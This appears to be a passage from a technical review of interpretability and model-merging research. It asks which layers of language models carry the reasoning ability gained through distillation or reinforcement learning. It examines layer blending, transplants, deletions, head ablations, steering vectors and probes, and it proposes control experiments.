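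*GRIP* (So, Wu and Lin, 2026) reports a similar contrast in the same two models. The researchers set all the weights halfway between Instruct and Thinking, then varied the coefficient of one type of matrix from 0 to 1. The table gives the range of average accuracy over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding.

| Matrices varied | Accuracy | Increase in answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 69.0–72.2% | 26% |
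| Feed-forward | 61.2–78.2% | 178% |

The feed-forward matrices hold most of a layer's weights, so varying them changes more of the model. The effect of attention may also depend on the setting. Attention made a difference of nine points on AIME 2025 when the feed-forward coefficient was 0.8, but at most about three on this broader average when the coefficient was 0.5.

GRIP, the method itself, uses reinforcement learning to choose the coefficients. Both models stay frozen, and training adjusts only 74 numbers: one for attention and one for the feed-forward network in each layer, one for the final normalisation and one for the shared embedding and output head. All start at 0.8. The reward favours answers that are correct and short. After 750 steps, the coefficients had settled at roughly these averages:

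| | Layers 0–8 | Layers 9–26 | Layers 27–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.85–0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Feed-forward | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The resulting model scored 76.5% on average, compared with 76.0% for Thinking, and used 27% fewer tokens.

These coefficients do not necessarily contradict the layer-range experiment, even though the early layers stay closest to Thinking and the middle feed-forward layers move furthest towards Instruct. The reward penalises length, so a low coefficient may mean that Thinking's weights in those layers make answers longer than necessary, not that they contribute little to reasoning. The early coefficients may have stayed near 0.8 because changing them had little effect on the reward. Individual layers also varied about as much as the bands did, with a standard deviation of around 0.30, so a layer's position explains only part of the pattern.

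The importance of the feed-forward matrices seems to conflict with Shao and Wu's copying experiment, in which a base model with distilled feed-forward matrices solved no AIME problems. This hybrid kept repeating the same few words, and its answers averaged 15,532 tokens, compared with 2,421 for the base model.

DeepSeek's distillation had changed the weights a lot, so the copied matrices probably didn't work with the base model's attention. That mismatch would make the hybrid fail even if the matrices contained much of what the distilled model had learned. Blending the Qwen siblings as whole models caused no such breakdown on AIME.

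### Merging methods with a coefficient for each layer

Most work on blending reasoning models aims to shorten their answers. Several methods treat each layer differently according to a measure of its importance, but which layers rank as important depends on the measure.

*QA-Merging* (Zhong, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal vectors of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with those of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same problems, measuring distance as one minus cosine similarity. The distance averaged 0.046 across the eight layers where it was largest, mostly middle to late ones, and 0.035 across the other 20.

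The method fits the blending coefficients only in those eight layers, averages the two models in the rest, and applies a linear correction to the output. The merged model scored 44.9% over seven benchmarks, compared with 44.3% for the distilled model, and its answers were 70% shorter. For the Qwen3-4B siblings, merging shortened answers by 48% but lowered the score from 79.3% to 76.4%.

This is weak evidence about depth because the selected layers differed only 1.3 times as much as the others. A large distance at one layer may also come from weight changes in earlier layers.

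When Zhong and colleagues dropped the layer selection, the average score over three benchmarks fell from 62.7% to 58.7%. Most of that loss came from AIME 2024, where the drop was equivalent to three problems out of 30. In another test, fitting more than eight layers improved the results slightly, so including the layers they had left out did no harm. Fitting eight randomly chosen layers would be a better test of the selection.

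Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Outlier Matters*, set each layer's coefficient according to its concentration of unusually large activations (outliers). Their method shortened answers by 55% on average and was 2.4–5.7% more accurate than existing merging methods. It also aligns the two models' activations and adjusts the coefficients for each input, so the improvement can't be attributed to the layer coefficients alone.

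Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, scored each layer by multiplying the squared size of its weight difference by an estimate of the curvature of the loss. In DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, this score peaked in the first and last layers, nearly the opposite of the QA-Merging profile. They estimated the curvature on random token sequences, so the estimate isn't specific to reasoning.

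The method still worked well. On the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, its best version scored 48.8% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.6% for a merge using the outlier method and 47.3% for the distilled model. A successful merge is therefore poor evidence that the method correctly identified the important layers. Many allocations may work, just as many different sets of weights worked in the masking experiments.

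### Copying layers from distilled models

In two experiments with distilled models, the early layers played a larger role. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) swapped attention output matrices between Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek's distilled version of it, then tested the hybrids on GSM8K.

Replacing one of the distilled model's output matrices with Llama's lowered accuracy by up to 6 points when the matrix was in an early or middle layer, and had little effect in later layers. Putting a single distilled output matrix into Llama raised accuracy slightly when it went into a middle layer. No single output matrix accounted for much of the difference between the models, although DeepSeek's distillation usually changes output matrices more than other types.

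Replacing layers cumulatively had a much larger effect. The distilled model's accuracy fell by up to 40 points after the first few replacements, then approached Llama's own level with further replacements. Song and colleagues infer that the early and middle layers are crucial to the distilled ability.

A poor fit between the two models' weights could produce the same curve. If the early layers only held what distillation had added, replacing them should reduce the model to about Llama's level and no further. A drop below that level, followed by a recovery as the remaining distilled weights are replaced, would mean that the two sets of weights were interfering with each other. Song and colleagues also always replaced the early layers first, so the effect of a layer's position is hard to separate from the effect of the replacement order. Starting from the last layer instead would help separate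 them.

In *OPMD*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) copied whole layers from a distilled model into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the same model before distillation. Unlike the usual distillation methods, theirs trains the student's internal vectors to match targets built with the help of a larger teacher. The table gives results on 40 problems from the AMC 2023 mathematics competition.

| Layers copied | Accuracy | Share of the full gain | Average tokens |
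|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 0% | 3,147 |
| 1–7 | 31.9% | 66% | 1,785 |
| 8–14 | 34.1% | 74% | 1,936 |
| 15–28 | 23.6% | 34% | 2,494 |
| All | 40.7% | 100% | 2,462 |

The second half of the model has twice as many layers as either of the other two groups but recovered only about half as much of the gain. The three shares add up to 174%, which means the layers could largely substitute for each other. In the Qwen3-4B siblings, the corresponding total was only 26%, which means most of the gain depended on the layers in combination.

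One reason may be that the training method gives the student direct targets for its internal vectors, so early layers can learn to produce vectors that later, unchanged layers can already use. Training also used small adapters and a low learning rate, which probably kept the copied layers compatible with the original ones. Some of the gain may come from more orderly answers, since copying layers shortened the answers in every case.

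Shi and colleagues also looked at how the models solved two of the problems. The fully distilled model used its preferred method in 11 of 16 attempts on each problem. The model with layers 8–14 used that method in 9 attempts on one problem and 10 on the other, while the model with layers 1–7 used it in only 4 and 5. Shi and colleagues chose these problems because the model with layers 1–7 had done badly on them, so the results are weak evidence of how the layers differ in general.

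### How a poor fit can imitate localisation

Two models can do the same computation but divide it differently between their layers. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a two-layer network with one weight per layer. Its loss is $(1-w_1w_2)^2$, so any two weights whose product is 1 give zero loss.

Suppose one model has the weights (2, 0.5) and another has (0.5, 2). Both are perfect. Copying weights from the second into the first gives:

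| Copied from the second model | Resulting weights | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Layer 2 | (2, 2) | 4 | 9 |
| Both layers | (0.5, 2) | 1 | 0 |

Replacing layer 2 does 16 times as much damage as replacing layer 1, even though the two models have exactly the same ability. The damage occurs only because the copied weight doesn't match its partner, so the losses don't show that the first model's ability is located in layer 2.

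A similar effect can make the middle layers of a real network stand out. Adilova and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers on the same task and averaged their weights. Averaging any single layer did no appreciable harm. Averaging larger groups of layers did harm in the middle of the network, but not at the shallow or deep end. Neither classifier had an ability that the other lacked, so the harm in the middle could not show where such an ability was stored. These were small vision networks, and language models that share most of their training should combine with less harm.

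Shi and colleagues encountered the problem when transplanting internal vectors instead of weights. They translated a teacher's vectors into the student's format and inserted them into the student. When they trained the translation to produce vectors numerically close to the student's own, the insertion could severely disrupt the student's writing. Accuracy rose substantially at a range of depths when they instead trained the translation to improve the student's performance. A failed transplant at some layer therefore doesn't show that the layer's information is useless.

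The fit between layers could also explain part of why the effects of blending different layers in the Qwen3-4B siblings don't add up. When only layers 12–23 are blended, they have unblended layers on both sides. Also blending layers 24–35 removes one of these boundaries, and blending layers 0–11 removes the other. Some of the 11 points gained from blending the first third may therefore come from a smoother transition between layers. Such interactions may also be why one vision-language transplant outperformed both of the models it came from.

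### Controls for a poor fit

As a control, researchers could copy the same layers from a neutral donor, a model whose weights are equally far from the recipient's but which is no better at reasoning, such as one fine-tuned on unrelated text. The resulting drop in performance would estimate how much a poor fit at that depth hurts performance. Random noise of equal size is a weaker substitute, because Adilova and colleagues found that it harmed vision networks much less than an equally large step towards another trained model.

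Researchers should also test transplants in both directions. If a band of layers carries the reasoning ability, adding those layers to the direct-answer model should produce reasoning, and replacing them in the reasoning model should remove it. A poor fit can do harm in either direction, though not necessarily equally. In Adilova and colleagues' vision transformers, the same change often damaged one model of a pair much more than the other. Testing how well each hybrid predicts ordinary text would help show whether a transplant damaged reasoning in particular or the model as a whole. Experiments that remove whole layers need the same test.

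A third option is to repair the connection. QA-Merging partly does this with a linear correction, and removing it lowered the average over three benchmarks from 62.7% to 59.9%. But Zhong and colleagues fitted the correction to worked solutions, so it may have restored some reasoning directly. Fitting it to ordinary text would be a cleaner test, because if the hybrid then began to reason, the copied layers probably already contained the ability.

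Blending every third layer would be a simple extra run for the Qwen3-4B siblings. It would change as many layers as blending one continuous third, but create many more boundaries between blended and unblended layers. If accuracy fell well below that of each continuous third, the fit between neighbouring layers would be affecting the results. If it was close to their average, the differences between the thirds would be more likely to reflect depth.

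## Which layers reasoning depends on, whether or not they changed

Deleting a single layer can remove most of a model's mathematical ability, and these critical layers are largely the same before and after reasoning training. But which layers seem critical depends on the task, how researchers score the answers and how they disable the layer. Studies of models' internal activity also point to several different depths.

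### Deleting one layer at a time

Nepal and colleagues deleted layers from the base, instruction-tuned, distilled and RLVR-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by setting the layers' matrices to zero. They tested the models on 1,000 problems from GSM8K and the 500 problems in MATH-500.

In the Qwen models, deleting layer 23 of 28 (numbered from 0), about five sixths of the way through, did the most damage. In the Llama models, deleting layer 15 or 18 of 32, near the middle, did the most. Removing one of these layers reduced accuracy by 60–80%. The pattern was largely the same in all four versions and at all five levels of problem difficulty. Deleting layer 1 in Qwen, or the first two layers in Llama, did broader damage, leaving the models unable to write coherent text.

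As a control, Nepal and colleagues used 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA. No layer stood out, and the largest drops were only 10–30%. They conclude that mathematical reasoning relies on specialised layers that form during pretraining.

Trivia questions are a weaker control than they look because their answers are short, while a worked solution needs many correct steps in a row. Suppose a model gets 99.5% of steps right without layer A and 98% without layer B. The difference in accuracy would be 1.5 points on one-step questions, but on 100-step problems accuracy would be about 61% without layer A and 13% without layer B. Layer B would look critical for mathematics even if it did nothing specific to mathematics. A long task that needs no reasoning, such as copying a list of names, would be a better control.

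The sample answers also suggest that the critical layers may be needed for calculation more than for the checking and backtracking that distinguish a long chain of thought. Without layer 23, the Qwen base model set up a reading-speed problem correctly but calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, the Llama base model followed a sensible plan but calculated 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern.

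*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) gives some independent evidence that training doesn't change the pattern. It compared DeepSeek's distilled models with their base models using five kinds of probe, including layer skipping, and found no significant difference in how much of their depth the models used. The models also didn't use more of their depth on harder problems.

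### Why studies disagree about the critical layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, concluded that the middle layers matter most. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B-Base and checked the pattern in two other Qwen3 base models, Llama-3.1-8B and an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model. They skipped one layer $s$ and measured how much this disturbed each later layer $l$:

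$$D(s,l) = \frac{\|\Delta_l - \tilde{\Delta}_l\|}{\|\Delta_l\|},$$

where $\Delta_l$ is what layer $l$ normally adds to the running vector and $\tilde{\Delta}_l$ is what it adds when layer $s$ is missing. Skipping a middle layer caused the largest disturbances, even when the model skipped it only while reading the prompt and used it normally while writing the answer.

This measures a layer's influence on later layers, which may differ from its influence on the answer. The last layer has no later layers to influence, so it can't be scored. Yet when Song and colleagues deleted layers from Qwen3-8B, removing the last layer was among the most damaging deletions on GSM8K. Substantial losses, exceeding 50 points in the worst cases, came from deleting layer 6, 23 or 35, which are in the early, middle and last thirds of the model.

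Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy directly by removing attention heads from Gemma3-12B-IT. They ranked the heads by how much their activity combined information across heads instead of preserving what was already there. Accuracy on GSM8K fell fastest when they removed the combining heads first and slowest when they started with the preserving heads. The combining heads were concentrated in the middle layers in Qwen3-8B-Base but were more spread out in Gemma. Their exact depth also varied among the other models.

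The scoring method can change which layers appear to matter, even when the model and questions stay the same. Song and colleagues deleted layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. When they compared the probabilities the models gave to the answer options, mainly the earliest layers mattered. When the models had to write out their answers, deleting middle and late layers also caused substantial losses.

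Another choice is what to put in place of the missing part. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, divide a head's output for a given input $x$ into an average and a deviation from it:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Setting the output to zero removes both its average and $\delta(x)$, but replacing it with its average removes only $\delta(x)$. Suppose a head always adds between 9 and 11 to some coordinate, with an average of 10. Zeroing the head shifts the coordinate by about 10, while replacing its output with the average shifts it by at most 1. Later layers might fail after zeroing just because they have always received the extra 10, even if the head's response to the problem was unimportant.

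Deleting a whole layer also removes its average contribution, so some of Nepal and colleagues' critical layers could be supplying a large constant that later layers depend on. Replacing each layer's output with its average would test this, although a suitable average is hard to choose when answers differ so much in length and content.

### Long answers depend on almost every layer

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied longer reasoning in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*. One of their models, s1.1-7B, is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on reasoning traces, so it has the same 28-layer design as the Qwen models in which layer 23 stood out. They deleted its layers one at a time and found that almost every layer mattered for performance on AIME 2024 with up to 8,192 tokens of thinking.

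With only 30 problems, small differences between layers are unreliable. But the overall result fits the compounding-error calculation, in which slight damage to each step becomes serious as answers get longer. It also suggests that the layers critical for school-level mathematics may not be the ones critical for long chains of thought.

Many of the damaged models got stuck in loops. The next table shows how s1.1-7B behaved after a standard pruning method removed one layer, and again after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the remaining weights on reasoning traces. An answer counts as looping if it repeats the same 30-token sequence at least ten times. Another language model counted the other behaviours in answers to AIME problems.

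| | Original | One layer removed | Removed, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping answers | 30% | 83% | 0% |
| Checks, average count | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Backtracking, average count | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Subgoals, average count | 5.0 | 2.4 | 4.1 |

Fine-tuning brought checking and backtracking back to about their original frequency, but it did not restore the model's ability to benefit from longer thinking. A model can therefore recover these habits without the accuracy that normally comes with them, so a drop in accuracy after deleting a layer is poor evidence that the habits depend on that layer.

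### Attention heads that appear after training

Park and colleagues looked for attention heads that become influential during reasoning training. They used prompts that ended with the opening of an answer, either in the reasoning model's style ("Okay, so I have this problem") or in the original model's, and estimated how much each connection between parts of the model contributed to the difference in its output. They counted a head as "emergent" if it passed the cut-off in the reasoning model but not in the original model.

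| Training | Emergent heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Depth in Qwen | Depth in Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distillation | 32 | early to middle | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 34 | middle to late | early to middle |
| GRPO on a large mathematics set | 19 | scattered | early to middle |

The first two rows use essentially the same method, but the heads appeared at different depths. The same fine-tuning data also produced heads at different depths in Qwen and Llama. The training method alone therefore doesn't determine where the heads appear.

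Fine-tuning and GRPO differed more clearly in timing. During fine-tuning, about half of the new heads appeared within 100 steps, and most remained until the end. During GRPO in the Qwen model, heads kept appearing and disappearing, and their number rose and fell with the reward.

The two prompts differ in style, so some of these heads may have more to do with the style of an answer than with reasoning. A head can also become influential without any change to its own weights. Park and colleagues also studied Qwen3-8B, which has a thinking mode that users can turn off. Turning it off brought many additional heads into use, although the weights were the same.

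To test whether the models needed the emergent heads, they set the outputs of five to ten heads at a time to zero in DeepSeek's distilled models:

| Heads removed | 1.5B: AIME 2024 | 1.5B: AIME 2025 | 7B: AIME 2024 | 7B: AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 26.6% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| Emergent heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 53.3% | 46.6% |
| Heads found only in the starting model's circuit | 30.0% | 23.3% | 53.3% | 43.3% |
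| Heads used for TriviaQA | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

With the emergent heads removed, the smaller model solved one fewer problem on AIME 2024 and three fewer on AIME 2025. Removing the heads it used for trivia left it unable to solve any. The larger model solved four more problems on AIME 2024 without its emergent heads. So whether a head had emerged was a poor guide to whether the model depended on it.

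Removing the heads that emerged during fine-tuning reduced scores on three mathematics benchmarks almost to zero, which makes these heads seem more important. But Park and colleagues compare those results with the scores of the model before fine-tuning, such as 56.0% on MATH-500, so they may have removed the heads from that earlier model. If so, the heads were already indispensable before fine-tuning.

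Scaling the heads' activity was no more conclusive for GRPO. Park and colleagues scaled heads from an early stage of training on GSM8K in the starting model. Both halving their activity and raising it by 30% increased the MATH-500 score and lowered the AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 3.3%. If these heads simply helped with one benchmark and hindered the other, the two changes should have had opposite effects.

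### Rebuilding reasoning in a base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to produce a reasoning model's behaviour without changing the base model's weights. They sorted the reasoning model's sentences by their internal vectors into 5 to 15 categories, each a kind of reasoning step. For each category, they trained a vector to make the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's next token. They added this vector to the base model's internal vectors about 37% of the way through its layers.

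The base model then generated the answer. Whenever the base and reasoning models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's internal activity determined which vector to add. A small network set the vector's strength.

Across three mathematics benchmarks, this recovered an average of 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model for four models trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% for four distilled models. The fairest comparison is between models made from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. These are the results on MATH-500:

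| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Base model with vectors | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| QwQ-32B | fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds or alters abilities. This fits the evidence that distillation usually changes the weights much more than reinforcement learning does.

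The controls suggest that the vectors matter. In two models trained with reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. Choosing the category at random recovered only 20–28%, and random vectors of the same length made the base model perform worse than it did with no vectors.

However, the reasoning model ran throughout and chose when to intervene, so the base model did not reason by itself. Some of the gap may also come from failing to present answers properly, since Qwen2.5-32B solved only about 70% of GSM8K's school-level problems before steering. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that a limitation in how they trained the vectors could explain the low recovery for distilled models. They also limited answers to 2,048 tokens, which excludes very long chains of thought.

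The experiment provides little evidence about depth. Venhoff and colleagues chose the 37% position because earlier work had found it effective for changing behaviour, and they did not compare it with other positions. Sinii and colleagues had found that steering vectors in most layers improve accuracy, so success at one depth doesn't show that the reasoning takes place there.

### Probing thirteen checkpoints

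Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B-Instruct through RLVR by testing 13 public checkpoints, from step 200 to step 2,600, on GSM8K. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. With 256 attempts at each of 128 problems, the model solved 121 at the first checkpoint and 124 at the last.

They then inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained simple classifiers, or probes, to detect the errors from the model's internal vectors. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen faulty example above a correct one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the added-3 error, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all checkpoints, a range no larger than the uncertainty in the measurements.

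The pattern of AUROC across layers also changed little between checkpoints. In a larger sample from five checkpoints, average AUROC rose from 0.52 at the embedding to 0.98 at layer 6 of 16, then fell to 0.81 at the last layer. Only layer 13's AUROC varied between checkpoints by more than the expected noise, and it showed no consistent trend.

The same method detected a change at the final answer token, where a probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93. At the reasoning steps, the probe did little better than chance. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed the model's output without changing how it represents reasoning errors.

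This is good evidence that one kind of internal information stayed the same, but the setup made finding no change more likely. The model improved by only 3.3 points, on problems that need about 180 tokens of working, and any change in the first 200 steps would have happened before the earliest checkpoint. At layer 6, the probe was already too accurate to improve much. A probe also shows only that information about an error is present. RLVR could teach a model to act on that information, by going back and correcting the error, without making the error easier to detect.

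### Needed and changed are different properties

Deleting a layer and restoring its original weights answer different questions. Deletion tests whether the model needs the layer at all, while restoration tests whether it needs what training did to the layer. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 80%, and three of its layers give these results:

| | Size of the weight change | Accuracy if deleted | Accuracy if restored to its original weights |
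|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | small | 15% | 79% |
| Layer B | small | 15% | 60% |
| Layer C | large | 78% | 79% |

Layer A is indispensable, but training hardly affected its usefulness. Layer C changed the most, but the model performs almost as well with that change undone, or even with the layer removed.

Both cases have partial counterparts in real models. Layer 23 in the Qwen models was already critical before reasoning training, so its importance doesn't show that training did anything useful there. In the vision-language model OpenMMReasoner, the middle layers had the largest updates, but freezing them during reinforcement learning still gave the highest mathematics score. These counterparts are only partial because training probably changed layer 23 at least slightly, and the other layers in OpenMMReasoner could have compensated for the frozen ones.

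Layer B is a serious objection to separating too sharply how much a layer changed from how much reasoning depends on it. Its weights changed as little as layer A's, but that change produced 20 of the 30 points gained. This could easily happen in a critical layer, since all later computation depends on its output. For example, if its gradient were four times another layer's, an update of the same size could have four times the effect.

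Existing evidence doesn't show how common layers like B are. In Sawant's GRPO run, the largest layer gradient was only about twice the smallest, which suggests a limited advantage, but that run used one small model. The layers with the highest layer contribution are mostly in the middle, whereas Qwen's layer 23 is in the last third, so the layer a model depends on most may not be the best one to train.

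Song and colleagues' experiments on DeepSeek's distilled Llama model come closer to a direct test. Deleting a whole layer lowered the GSM8K score by up to about 60 points, while restoring one layer's attention output matrix to Llama's original lowered it by at most 6. Performance depended far more on some layers than on the distilled version of that one matrix. But the other six matrices in the layer kept their distilled weights, and they may account for more of the improvement from distillation.

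Researchers could run the full test on Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which was trained directly from Qwen2.5-7B. They would restore each of its 28 layers to its original weights, one at a time, leaving the other 27 as they are. If layer 23 is like layer B, restoring it should remove much more of the gain than restoring another layer whose weights changed by a similar amount. If it is like layer A, restoring it should make little difference, even though deleting it is disastrous.

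Restoring one layer might also have little effect because other layers learned the same thing. To check this, researchers could add only layer 23's weight change to the base model and measure how much the model improves. This would combine a model with its direct starting point, rather than blend a range of layers from two sibling models, and the update is small enough that a poor fit between layers should be less of a problem. Researchers should use problems that need thousands of tokens and measure arithmetic errors separately from checking and backtracking, because a layer critical for calculation may have little to do with how the model learned to reason at length.
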